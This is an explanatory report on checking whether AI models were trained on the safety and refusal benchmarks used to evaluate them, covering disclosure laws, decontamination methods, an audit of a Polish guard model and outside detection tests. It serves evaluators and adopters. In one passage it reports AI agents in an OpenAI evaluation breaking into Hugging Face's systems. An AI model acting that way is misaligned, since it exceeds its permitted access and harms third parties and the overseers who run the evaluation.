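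California's AB 2013, also passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. From January 2026, it requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so the summary should cover safety training too. But the summary could easily include a 400-prompt benchmark under a general entry such as "publicly available datasets" without naming it.

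Neither law requires a developer to report overlap with safety tests. Both may change, so the hospital's lawyers should work from the current texts. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is not a strong sign that a developer is open about its training data. Signatories scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about how people use the models, such as usage policies.

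### Why developers keep training data secret

Competition is probably the main reason companies keep their training data secret. Much of a model's advantage over others comes from how its data was chosen and cleaned, and a rival could easily copy a published dataset. The Index is consistent with this, because companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, the two main inputs. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and still sell models, but IBM may have less to lose than a company whose business depends on having the best model.

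Copyright gives developers a second motive for secrecy. Anthropic settled Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion, and a detailed list of sources would help the next claimant. For adopters this is a poor reason, because they would want to know about a legal risk of that size. Licensing is a better reason, because a developer that has licensed books or news articles usually has no right to republish them and so could not release its full training data.

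Privacy is a stronger objection where developers train on conversations with their users. Removing names from millions of conversations is difficult, and for a medical product a mistake could be serious. Safety data also raises a security concern, because a complete set of refusal examples would show attackers which kinds of request the developer had prepared for and which it had missed. This risk seems real but modest. Tulu 3's safety data is public, and attackers can already look for gaps by sending a model thousands of prompts.

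All four arguments apply mainly to publishing the data itself. They have little force against publishing a single number, such as the share of a benchmark's prompts that appear in the training data. Rivals couldn't copy anything from that number, and it wouldn't reveal anyone's conversations. It could embarrass the developer, which may partly explain why developers don't publish it. Much of the silence may also be neglect. A system card with dozens of tests has little room for the details of each one, and Zhang and colleagues found that developers had few incentives to do the extra work. Three developers supplied information once someone asked, which fits neglect better than a policy of secrecy.

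### Publishing data, publishing figures, or letting someone check

Publishing the training data is the most complete remedy. Anyone can check any test against it, including one written years later, and use better methods than the developer did. Spiesberger and colleagues could find reworded duplicates in Olmo 3's data only because the data was public. The hospital would not search several terabytes of text itself, but it could rely on researchers who had. For most commercial models, though, the objections about licensed and private material will probably prevent this.

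Publishing an overlap figure for each test is much easier, but the figure means little unless the developer explains how it was calculated. Developers usually look for sequences of words that appear in both the test and the training data, but they count the matches in different ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 12-word sentence that contains ten sequences of three consecutive words, three of which also occur in the training data. If one match is enough, the whole sentence counts as overlapping. If the developer reports the share of sequences that match, the overlap is 3 in 10, or 30%. If it reports the share of words that fall inside a matching sequence, the overlap is 7 in 12, or 58%.

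A match does not always mean that a question has leaked. A test built from news articles will match a training set that includes the same articles. A law-school admission test will match because of a stock phrase such as "Which one of the following could be". The developer should therefore say what kind of text matched and give the score on the items that did not match. It should also say which data it searched, because "training data" might mean only the pretraining collection, while a safety prompt is most likely to turn up in post-training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers don't keep a clear record of these stages even internally.

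Confidential checking is meant to overcome the objections to publication without relying entirely on the developer's own account. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which an outside party publishes the test sets and a script. The developer runs the script on its private data and returns an overlap score for each test item. The outside party then combines the scores and publishes only the totals. Almost all the developers the researchers dealt with were willing to share scores for individual items if they did not have to reveal which item each score belonged to or what text had matched. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but wide adoption proved difficult.

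The protocol standardises the calculation, which would make models easier to compare, but it does not prove that the developer ran the script on all its data. To confirm that, the outside party would need to see the data or at least inspect how the developer ran the search. A recent investigation suggests that such access is feasible. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining what had happened. According to Angulo and colleagues, the investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI removed some details from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators relied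 on the company for parts of the technical account. They examined records of the agents' behaviour rather than training data, but a check of training data would raise the same questions about independence and redaction.

An ordinary adopter can most realistically ask for an overlap figure and the method used to calculate it. An inspection makes more sense for a regulator or a group of hospitals buying together.

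### A worked disclosure request

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score. It has four fields: the groups within the score, the effort behind the test, the controls for contamination, and whether anyone can regenerate the test. For each type of contamination, the reporter enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The reporter must give one of three reasons for an "unknown": nobody in their position could verify the answer, they could have checked but did not, or they know the answer but are keeping it confidential.

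The form is designed mainly for capability scores, but it needs only small changes for a refusal test. In the invented exchange below, the hospital asks about the model that refused 380 of 400 harmful requests. The hospital asks two questions about direct contamination, one for each stage of training.

| Field | What the hospital asks | The developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Groups within the score | How many requests of each kind did the model refuse? | 31 of 40 medical requests and 349 of 360 others |
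| Effort behind the test | Which version, what settings, how many attempts, and did you try to get round refusals? | The version on sale, default settings, one attempt each, and no |
| Direct, pretraining | How many of the 400 prompts are in the data, and how did you search? | Unknown: not assessed |
| Direct, post-training | The same question | Not controlled: text matching found 52 prompts, all refused. The model refused 328 of the other 348. |
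| Derivative | Did you train on the documents behind the prompts? | Unknown: withheld under a supplier's contract |
| Temporal | Does any prompt depend on an outcome that became known later? | Not applicable |
| Distributional | What is the refusal rate on reworded prompts? | Unknown: not assessed |
| Acquired | Could the model look anything up during the test? | Not applicable: no tools or web access |
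| Fresh test items | Has anyone published the procedure for writing the prompts? | No, only the prompts |

The first row may matter more to the hospital than anything about contamination. The overall score was 95%, but the refusal rate on medical requests was 77.5%, with a plausible range of about 62% to 88%. The second row shows that the score covers only people who ask once and give up. If harmful answers become more common with repeated attempts, the 5% harmful-response rate is a lower limit.

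The 52 overlapping prompts make little difference, since the refusal rate without them is 94%. Text matching misses reworded copies, though, so 52 is a minimum. The hospital should press hardest on the two entries marked "not assessed". The developer can test reworded prompts without opening its training data, so it has no good reason to skip that test. It can also search its own pretraining data with the script that Writer used, which Zhang and colleagues have published. Where an entry is marked "withheld", the hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or propose that the developer give the answer to a third party.

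A reply of "unverifiable" from the developer would deserve more suspicion. An outside evaluator can often say this honestly, having no access to the data. It makes sense from a developer only in special cases, such as when the developer trained on the outputs of another company's model and doesn't know what that model was trained on.

Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the answers on the form. A developer can write "controlled" in every row, and nobody has yet studied how well people complete the form in practice. The hospital can reduce this problem by attaching the completed form to the contract and naming the exact model version, so that a false answer has legal consequences. It should also require a new form when the developer updates the model.

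Before the hospital sends its first private test prompt, it also needs a contract in which the developer agrees not to train on the hospital's prompts and to delete them within a stated time. Developers may store what evaluators send them and use it to train later models, which is one of the ways Zhang and colleagues describe test data coming to overlap with training data. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through their web interfaces.

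## How to judge a claim that the data was decontaminated

Decontamination means finding test material in the training data and removing either that material or the affected test items. A developer that claims to have done this may have searched only for identical text, or it may have combined several methods and had a language model check the results. In the invented exchange with the hospital, the developer reported that text matching had found 52 of the 400 prompts in its post-training data. The reliability of that count depends on how the matching worked.

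### The steps, and one short example

The developer first normalises the training texts and the test items by removing differences that don't affect meaning, such as capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. It then searches for matches, applies a threshold for how close a match must be to count, and removes material based on the matches that qualify.

Mistakes in normalising can make the search fail for a whole benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model in which Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded test items, describes how the first version of the team's search tool failed on SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of a preprocessing fault. The tool also mishandled DROP, another reading test, with short questions about a passage. The team noticed and revised the tool, but a developer that took an empty result as a sign of clean data might have missed the problem.

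The table shows which of four training texts each method would flag for the harmless 12-word test prompt "Explain how to remove a wine stain from a white cotton shirt."

| Text in the training data | Exact match | 13 words in a row | 8 words in a row | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "EXPLAIN how to remove a wine stain from a white cotton shirt!" | Yes, once normalised | No | Yes | Yes |
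| "Our homework was to explain how to remove a wine stain from a white cotton shirt, so I tried salt." | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| "Explain how to remove a wine stain from a white marble worktop." | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Possibly, wrongly |
| "How do I get claret out of a pale cotton blouse?" | No | No | No | Probably |

The exact match here compares whole texts, so it misses the copy inside the homework post. The 8-word rule finds that copy, but it also flags the question about marble, which shares ten words in a row with the prompt but needs a different answer. Only a comparison of meaning is likely to find the question about claret.

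The 13-word rule finds no matches because the prompt has only 12 words. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 runs of n consecutive words, or none if L is smaller than n, so the prompt has five runs of 8 words and none of 13. A developer that requires 13 matching words, with no fallback for shorter items, can never flag the prompt, however many times it appears in the training data.

Many refusal benchmarks consist of one-sentence requests, so this gap could be large. Suppose 150 of the hospital's 400 prompts have 12 words or fewer. A 13-word rule could then match only the other 250, and the 52 matches found would be 21% of those. If the short prompts overlap at the same rate, the developer missed about 31 more. The hospital should ask whether the rule counts words or tokens, since a 12-word prompt can come to 13 tokens or more. It should also ask how the developer checks prompts that are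 too short for the rule. Searching for the whole prompt would be a reasonable fallback.

### What each method finds, misses and costs

Exact matching takes little compute, even on very large collections, and it rarely flags uncontaminated text. But it misses a copy if even one word has been changed.

Matching on runs of words, usually called n-gram matching, is the standard method. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a typical version. It slides a 13-token window along each training task, one token at a time, and flags the task if any window also appears in the benchmark. Longer windows produce fewer chance matches but miss more edited copies. In the release documents that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, the window ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, then looked for matching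 strings of 50 characters, or for the whole item if it was shorter. The wine-stain prompt has 49 letters, so this check would look for all of it. Cheng and colleagues describe a version that allows a set number of mismatched tokens.

A rule that removes a sample after a single match can discard a lot of uncontaminated training data. *MiST* (2026), a project to train cybersecurity models, used such a rule with a window of 13 and removed about 3.78% of its training samples. Most of the removed samples were synthetic texts about known attack techniques and software flaws, and their wording sometimes overlapped with test prompts that cited the same catalogue entries. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a narrower rule. Apart from exact copies, it removes a matching prompt only if the prompt also shares something specific with the test item, such as a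 quoted title or a named source. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

Canary filtering probably takes the least effort. The developer drops every file that contains a benchmark's canary string. This works for prompts of any length, but only if the string stays attached to them. Someone who pastes twenty prompts into a forum post will probably leave out the string, and some benchmarks never had one. The filter therefore works well on copies of the original file but poorly on scattered copies, which are the hardest to track.

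Embedding search uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can find paraphrases and translations, which matter because training on them can also raise a score. But two texts can have similar embeddings because they share a style or topic, even if they don't ask the same thing. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, the share of true duplicates rose with similarity, from near zero to between 60% and 85% at the highest similarities, so no threshold cleanly separates duplicates from the rest.

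This kind of search also takes the most computing power. Embedding 260GB of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, took about two days on eight H100 processors. Computing power is a weaker excuse for not searching post-training data, which is much smaller.

Because embedding search produces many false matches, some developers have a language model check the closest pairs. NVIDIA describes a thorough version of this in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its program compared each post-training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks, using both n-grams and embeddings. A language model then classified each shortlisted pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or a harmless resemblance.

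NVIDIA also tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered copies of questions from two capability benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of other questions from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered copies from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one of the other questions. This is better evidence than most developers offer, although NVIDIA made the altered copies itself, and copies that occur naturally may be harder to recognise. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked their own judge against human labels, it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem included the test problem as part of a broader task.

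The same team re-created several developers' published procedures and ran them on the duplicates it had confirmed in Olmo 3's data. The best single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.57% of those from MBPP, a set of Python exercises. The threshold seems to matter a lot. GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.1% of the Codeforces duplicates, while the procedure for Claude Opus 4.5, which uses a longer window, caught 0.8%.

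However, these figures are a poor guide to refusal tests. About 63% of the Codeforces duplicates were problems stated differently but with the same underlying algorithm, and harmful requests have no close equivalent to this kind of duplicate. Text matching could therefore work better on refusal prompts, or it could work worse because they are short.

### The Baszta audit

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a guard model that sorts Polish text into five categories of harm. The model has 124 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 26,248 texts from public datasets and their own synthetic prompts. Unlike an adopter, they could search the training data. Before reporting results on six public benchmarks, they searched their training and validation data for every benchmark item, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

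| Benchmark | Items | Found in the data | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Scored the other 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Scored the other 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Scored all of them |
| PolyGuardPrompts, Polish part | 1,725 | 0 | Scored all of them |

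The training pool included the test splits of PL-Guard as ordinary data. PL-Guard looked like the best of the six tests because it had careful manual labels and 200 safe examples, qualities that also make a dataset attractive for training. Baszta had an F1 of 0.997 on its unsafe texts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful texts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Baszta also flagged only 1% of the safe texts and did no worse on the adversarial version.

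On the four remaining benchmarks, the model's F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. These benchmarks differ from PL-Guard in task and labelling, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of contamination. Retraining the model without the PL-Guard splits and testing it again would measure it. Even so, an adopter who saw only the PL-Guard results would have thought the model nearly perfect.

Górski and colleagues say clearly that exact matching can miss contamination. KLEJ CBD comes from a larger collection of Polish posts that also supplied some of Baszta's data, so near-copies of the remaining 851 items could remain in the training data. The audit found none of the 520 prompts from Gadzi Język, the benchmark used for the paper's main comparison with a rival guard model. But the developers had written synthetic training prompts to match that benchmark's style, as commands to an AI model, and had used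 its scores to choose their best model. Its prompts also derive from an English collection of harmful requests, so an exact-match check would miss a different Polish translation of the same request.

The developers also could not search the training data of most of the other guard models in their comparisons. One of those models may have been trained on HateCheck-PL, for example, and readers could not tell from the published table.

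The audit is still strong in one respect, because it lists each benchmark with its counts and led the developers to withdraw their best-looking result. A more sophisticated search would be less useful to the hospital if it reported only "no significant contamination".

### What developers state about safety tests

Developers often describe filtering for capability tests without making clear whether they also filtered for safety tests. Anthropic put the section on decontamination in the capabilities chapter of its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section with that title. The card's description of the training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The appendix includes blocklists for two capability tests, Humanity's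 Last Exam and BrowseComp, and the alignment chapter includes a training data review.

None of this shows whether Anthropic filtered out refusal or alignment tests. Deduplication removes repeated texts, so it can leave one copy of a test prompt in the training data. "Classification" could mean almost any kind of sorting. The hospital should read the training data review and then ask about each safety test by name.

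The main results table in NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3.5 Super covers coding, science, long documents and similar abilities, but includes no refusal test. The hospital would have to check whether any of the safety tests it relies on are among the 30 benchmarks in the decontamination search.

Older statements from other developers are little more helpful. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at release documents for models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Every method the documents named was a form of text matching. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details. The team also noted that newer releases either leave out the procedure or refer back to older documents.

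Developers can check safety benchmarks for overlap with their training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of late pretraining, compared three sets of harmful requests with its own safety training data. The data contained 2 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench (0.4%), 3 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest (1.5%), and 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails (19.6%), 185 of them as exact copies. Because overlap can vary this much, a clean result on one safety benchmark doesn't show that another is clean.

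### When removal does harm

After finding the BeaverTails overlap, the researchers kept the training data and scored the models on the other 804 prompts. For safety tests, this will often be better than deleting the overlapping training examples. A benchmark's makers can write new test prompts, but a model learns to refuse from harmful requests paired with good refusals. The requests closest to a safety test are often about the harms that matter most. If a developer deleted every training example that resembled a test prompt about overdoses, the hospital could get a less contaminated score from a model that handles overdose questions worse.

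In the Baszta experiments, Górski and colleagues removed all the synthetic training data from one version of the model, and its average F1 across the five categories on Gadzi Język fell from 0.633 to 0.472. Many of the removed texts imitated the benchmark's style, so part of the drop may just reflect less practice for that test.

But the practice may also have helped elsewhere. On PolyGuardPrompts, Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower for requests framed as role-play or fiction than for plain ones. For Sójka, a Polish guard model without such training data, it was 8.7 points lower. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, and the models differ in other ways.

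Dropping test items may leave a set that is easier or harder than the original, and it would have left PL-Guard with only one item. A sensible compromise is to delete exact copies and close paraphrases from the training data, keep other requests on the same subject, and write new training examples for any type of harm that has lost many examples. A language model can review the matches and distinguish a repeated request from one that only shares its topic, which a similarity threshold can't do reliably.

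### Questions that separate a strong claim from a weak one

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests? | "Standard benchmarks" | Each safety test, by name and version |
| Which training stages? | "The training data" | Separate results for pretraining, refusal examples and later training |
| Which method? | "Industry-standard filtering" | Text matching with a fallback for short prompts, embedding search, and review of the closest pairs |
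| Which threshold? | None given | The length of the run, in words or tokens, and how many matches count |
| How much did you find? | "A negligible amount" | The number of affected items in each test, and what you removed |
| What happened to the score? | One overall score | Scores with and without the affected items, and on reworded prompts |

The question about stages matters because a developer may concentrate on one of them. The Olmo team sensibly focused its search on the later part of base-model training, because models seem to memorise most near the end. Yet Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of ZebraLogic in the data for reinforcement learning, which comes after base-model training.

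A contamination rate can mislead when the developer divides by the size of the training data, because an adopter needs to know what share of the benchmark questions was affected. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining dataset, reports n-gram matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, calls the rate negligible, and describes the filtered data as free of contamination. Those documents affected 517 test items. NVIDIA removed only 0.09% of its post-training samples, but those samples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

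A report of zero matches could come from a broken search, so it is worth asking how well the search works. The developer can test it by planting known copies and paraphrases in the data and reporting how many the search catches, much as NVIDIA did with its judge. For the hospital's benchmark, the planted copies should include prompts shorter than 13 words.

If the developer removed the test material before training, there is no contaminated model to compare with, so the hospital should ask for results on reworded prompts. It should also ask whether anyone used the benchmark to guide development, because filtering the data doesn't undo that influence. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a project to train a model for industrial purchasing, is unusually frank about this. Its developers removed exact copies of their test items and filtered the rest by n-grams, but they acknowledge that paraphrases could remain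 and that errors on the test had shaped their training data. They therefore describe the benchmark as a development tool and don't claim it was a blind test.

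## How to look for contamination from outside

If a developer won't search its training data, or an adopter doubts the search, the adopter can look for signs that the model was trained on the test. Models tend to behave differently on text they were trained on, for instance by predicting it more accurately. How well an adopter can measure that difference depends on how much access it has to the model.

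| Access | Who has it | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Most customers of closed models | Completion and canary probes; comparing scores on the original and a reworded test |
| Token probabilities | Anyone running an open-weight model; few customers of closed ones | Membership inference; the ordering test; comparison with a reference model |
| Full weights | Anyone running an open-weight model | All of the above; probes of the model's internal activity; practice runs on a copy with known exposure |

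### Probes that need only text

In a completion probe, the adopter gives the model the opening of a test item and checks whether it continues with the original wording. A long exact match on unusual wording is hard to explain unless the model has seen the text. OpenAI used an elaborate version of this probe when it questioned models about SWE-bench Verified.

The probe works poorly on short items. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested a version that supplies 50 tokens and compares the next 50 with the original, but many refusal prompts are shorter than 50 tokens. The hospital could supply half of a 12-word prompt, but a correct continuation might be a common phrase. The hospital should use the longest prompts in the benchmark and run the same probe on similar prompts written after the model's release. If the model completes the newer prompts equally well,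 the matches show only that the prompts are predictable.

In a canary probe, an evaluator prompts the model to complete the benchmark's canary string. If the string contains 32 random characters with 16 possibilities each, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model that produces the right one was almost certainly trained on it. But the string may have come from a paper or filtering code that didn't include the test items. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because canary filtering doesn't remove copies of the prompts that lack the string.

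The adopter can also compare scores on the original test and a reworded version, since a model that has memorised the original should do worse on the rewording. This comparison needs a control, because rewording alone can change scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short description, *CleanScore* (2026) reports a gap of about 0.21 for clean models, which an adopter could mistake for contamination. The comparison can also miss contamination that helps equally on both versions. In Singh's experiments, the advantage from exposure was nearly the same after rewording, so the comparison would have detected almost none of it.

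Lau and colleagues propose a more sensitive method that tests one token at a time. The auditor gives the model the opening of a document and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeats the test with extracts from three other documents in the same dataset placed before the opening. The extracts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text, since they show the model the style and vocabulary, but more often worsen them on memorised text. An audit of 100 documents at 16 positions each takes at most 3,200 calls.

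Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Lau and colleagues tested their method on 11 open models with known training data, and it separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95. The completion probe scored 0.73, and two other text-only methods scored 0.67 and 0.56. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their method detected 89% of the seen datasets.

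These impressive figures come from a fairly easy version of the problem. The datasets were mostly large text collections, and all the unseen ones were newer than the models' training data, so the detector may partly have been distinguishing old text from new. For single documents, the AUC was about 0.74 at the recommended settings.

The method also did badly on the commercial models that many adopters use. It was unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because 93% of the replies without extracts answered as an assistant would instead of continuing the text. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had probably seen scored about the same as datasets from 2026. Nobody outside the developers knows what these five models were trained on, so the trial gives no error rate for them. The method requires the user to be able to write the start of the model's reply,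 and some providers have withdrawn that feature from newer models.

### Membership inference

An adopter who can read a model's token probabilities can try membership inference, which uses them to guess whether a text was in the training data. The simplest detector, called loss, measures how improbable the text's tokens are, on average, under the model. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but clichés and legal boilerplate have a low loss in any model.

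Researchers developed several corrections for this before 2025. Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, because few tokens should have very low probabilities in a text the model was trained on. The zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which is small for repetitive writing. Reference methods compare the loss with that of another model. They work best if the other model is similar and known not to have been trained on the text, but such a model is hard to identify when developers don't publish their training data.

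These older detectors are poor at identifying pretraining data. In the trial by Lau and colleagues, loss had an AUC of 0.59, Min-K% 0.60 and zlib 0.76, even though each method pooled evidence across a whole dataset.

Two newer approaches were designed for whole datasets. LLM Dataset Inference calculates several such measures for every item in a test, combines them, and checks whether the test is more familiar to the model than an otherwise similar comparison set that the model was not trained on. CoDeC needs no comparison set. It counts how often the model becomes less confident about an item when another item from the same dataset precedes it. The text-only method of Lau and colleagues adapts this idea.

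### The ordering test

The ordering test checks whether a model has memorized a whole benchmark file. Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never seen the file should not find the published order more likely than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The adopter measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the items many times and measures it again for each shuffle.

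p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least as high as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of the 999 shuffles scores as high, p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 999) = 0.001. If 19 did, p would be 0.02. A p of 0.001 means that a model with no exposure would produce a result this extreme about once in 1,000 tests, not that the model has a 0.1% chance of being clean.

The low false-alarm rate depends on the items being exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the file was made. This fails if the file groups similar items together, because any model assigns a higher probability to a chemistry question when it follows another one. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a knowledge test, because the ordering test had flagged models that could not have seen them. A safety benchmark that lists its prompts by type of harm would have the same problem.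 The hospital could avoid this by shuffling only within each type.

The test also misses a lot of contamination. Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion tokens and inserted each of ten test sets between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further trial, detection became reliable at around four copies. The inserted copies were verbatim and in the published order. In refusal training, where safety prompts are most likely to appear, developers usually shuffle the examples and present each one as a separate conversation. That would leave no order for the model to learn, so the test is nearly useless for this stage.

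Results on real models show how much the test depends on the exchangeability assumption. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in four public models. The lowest p-value among their 31 results was 0.001, which they treated as borderline because 31 tests have about a 3% chance of producing a value that low by luck. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. That could mean that contamination was widespread or that the files were not in random order. To tell which, an adopter needs to run the test on a model known to be clean, as Oren and colleagues did with BioMedLM, which was trained only on data from the medical database PubMed.

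The term "black box" in the paper's title is also misleading for today's adopters, because the test needs the probability the model assigns to text the adopter supplies, and most commercial interfaces no longer provide it.

### How often the detectors are right

Most detectors did well in the studies that introduced them, usually on large datasets and simple models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them under conditions closer to a real audit. It used 25 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, most of them post-trained, and datasets of roughly benchmark size. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The totals for each method are below, with inconclusive results counted as wrong.

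| Method | Correct results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Flagging a set that differs in difficulty or style; missing small sets |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | Missing real exposure |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Giving the same verdict on the seen and unseen parts of a benchmark |

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text as the comparison set. When it had only 2,000 documents to learn from, the artificial text was so unlike the real text that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart without consulting the audited model. With much more data, it was correct in 23 of 32 cases, up from 12, but an ordinary benchmark doesn't contain that much text.

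LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when the comparison set was a random portion of the same data. Zarzecki and colleagues then tested it on OLMo 2, an open model with known training data, using each benchmark's own training and test portions as the two sets. It correctly flagged the training portion of GSM8K, a mathematics test. But in all three model sizes, it also flagged the training portions of MMLU and DROP, which the model was not trained on. This is probably because the two portions of those benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. It was right in 12 of 18 cases in this trial, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15.

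The medical results are the most relevant to the hospital. Applied to seven medical models and two sets of medical exam questions, LLM Dataset Inference detected training on the questions in only 4 of 14 cases, and it raised no false alarms on the 14 unseen portions. The hospital can therefore place some trust in its positive results here, but very little in its negative ones. The study ran all three methods at their default settings, so careful tuning might improve them somewhat.

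### Reasoning models

Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning are even harder to check. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models and tried ten detectors on them. They trained a small Qwen model on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked answers from a stronger model. The detectors had to distinguish that half from the other. The model then went through reinforcement learning on clean questions, as a commercial reasoning model would.

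Before reinforcement learning, the contamination was fairly visible. The best detector, which uses a reference model, had an AUC of 0.89, and plain loss had 0.75. After reinforcement learning, these fell to 0.80 and 0.61. When the researchers extended the training to 156 steps, which is still a short run by commercial standards, loss and two related detectors dropped to about chance.

Most of the score inflation remained. Contamination had added 8.8 points to the model's average score, and after reinforcement learning the contaminated model still scored 5.0 points higher than a clean model given the same training. So reinforcement learning removed the signs of contamination faster than it removed the score advantage.

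Wang and colleagues also contaminated reasoning models after their training was otherwise finished. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet the best detector's AUC was only between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the model. The contaminated models had become more confident about both the seen and the unseen questions, so comparing the two halves did little to reveal the contamination. Olmo 3 had the same problem on MuSR.

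This evidence is limited because the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so results for a single test are noisy. Lau and colleagues found that traces of pretraining data mostly survived later training, but they studied large text collections, and the later training they tested was fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. The fading that Wang and colleagues describe may therefore apply mainly to test items added in post-training, as safety prompts often are.

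A developer could also put test items into the reinforcement learning stage. When Wang and colleagues did this, scores hardly changed, though they ran this stage only briefly. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to test detectors for this kind of contamination by mixing half the questions from two mathematics competitions into a larger set of training problems.

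### What full weights add

An adopter who has the weights can train a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the model has seen a text. Published results are poor so far. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites one such classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.54 for texts seen once and 0.52 for texts seen twice. Earlier trials that reported much better results often used seen and unseen texts from different periods, which a classifier can separate without using the model's activity.

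The greater benefit of having the weights is that the adopter can measure how good a detector is before relying on it. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) split a collection of texts at random, continued training a model on one half, and checked how well detectors could tell the halves apart. The hospital could do the same with 400 new prompts in the benchmark's style, training a copy of its open-weight model on 200 of them and running the detector on all 400. This test would probably overstate how good the detector is, because the copy has just seen the prompts, whereas a developer may have done other training after the model saw the benchmark.

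### Why refusal tests are harder to check

All of these trials used capability tests or general text. Refusal tests are probably harder to check for contamination, for several reasons. The first is that a refusal is very weak evidence that the model has seen the prompt. A model's solution to a programming problem may be so particular that only memory explains it, but a model can easily refuse a prompt it has never seen. Suppose a model refuses every prompt it has seen and 95% of those it hasn't. A refusal then multiplies the odds that it has seen the prompt by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

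Safety tests often have no answer key either. A mathematics question has one right answer, but someone has to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal, and that judgement depends on the scoring rules. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations use different judges, numbers of attempts and assumptions about the attacker. If the hospital compares a published refusal rate with one it measures itself, a stricter judge could produce a gap that looks like contamination.

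Refusal training may also leave few traces that detectors can find. In fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the answer, not the prompt, as Singh did. A model trained this way may have learned to refuse a prompt without learning to reproduce it, so a completion probe would find nothing. The model may also refuse to continue a harmful prompt, which would look as if it had not memorized the prompt.

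Finally, the sets are small. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the smallest share of seen items that a detector would find 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

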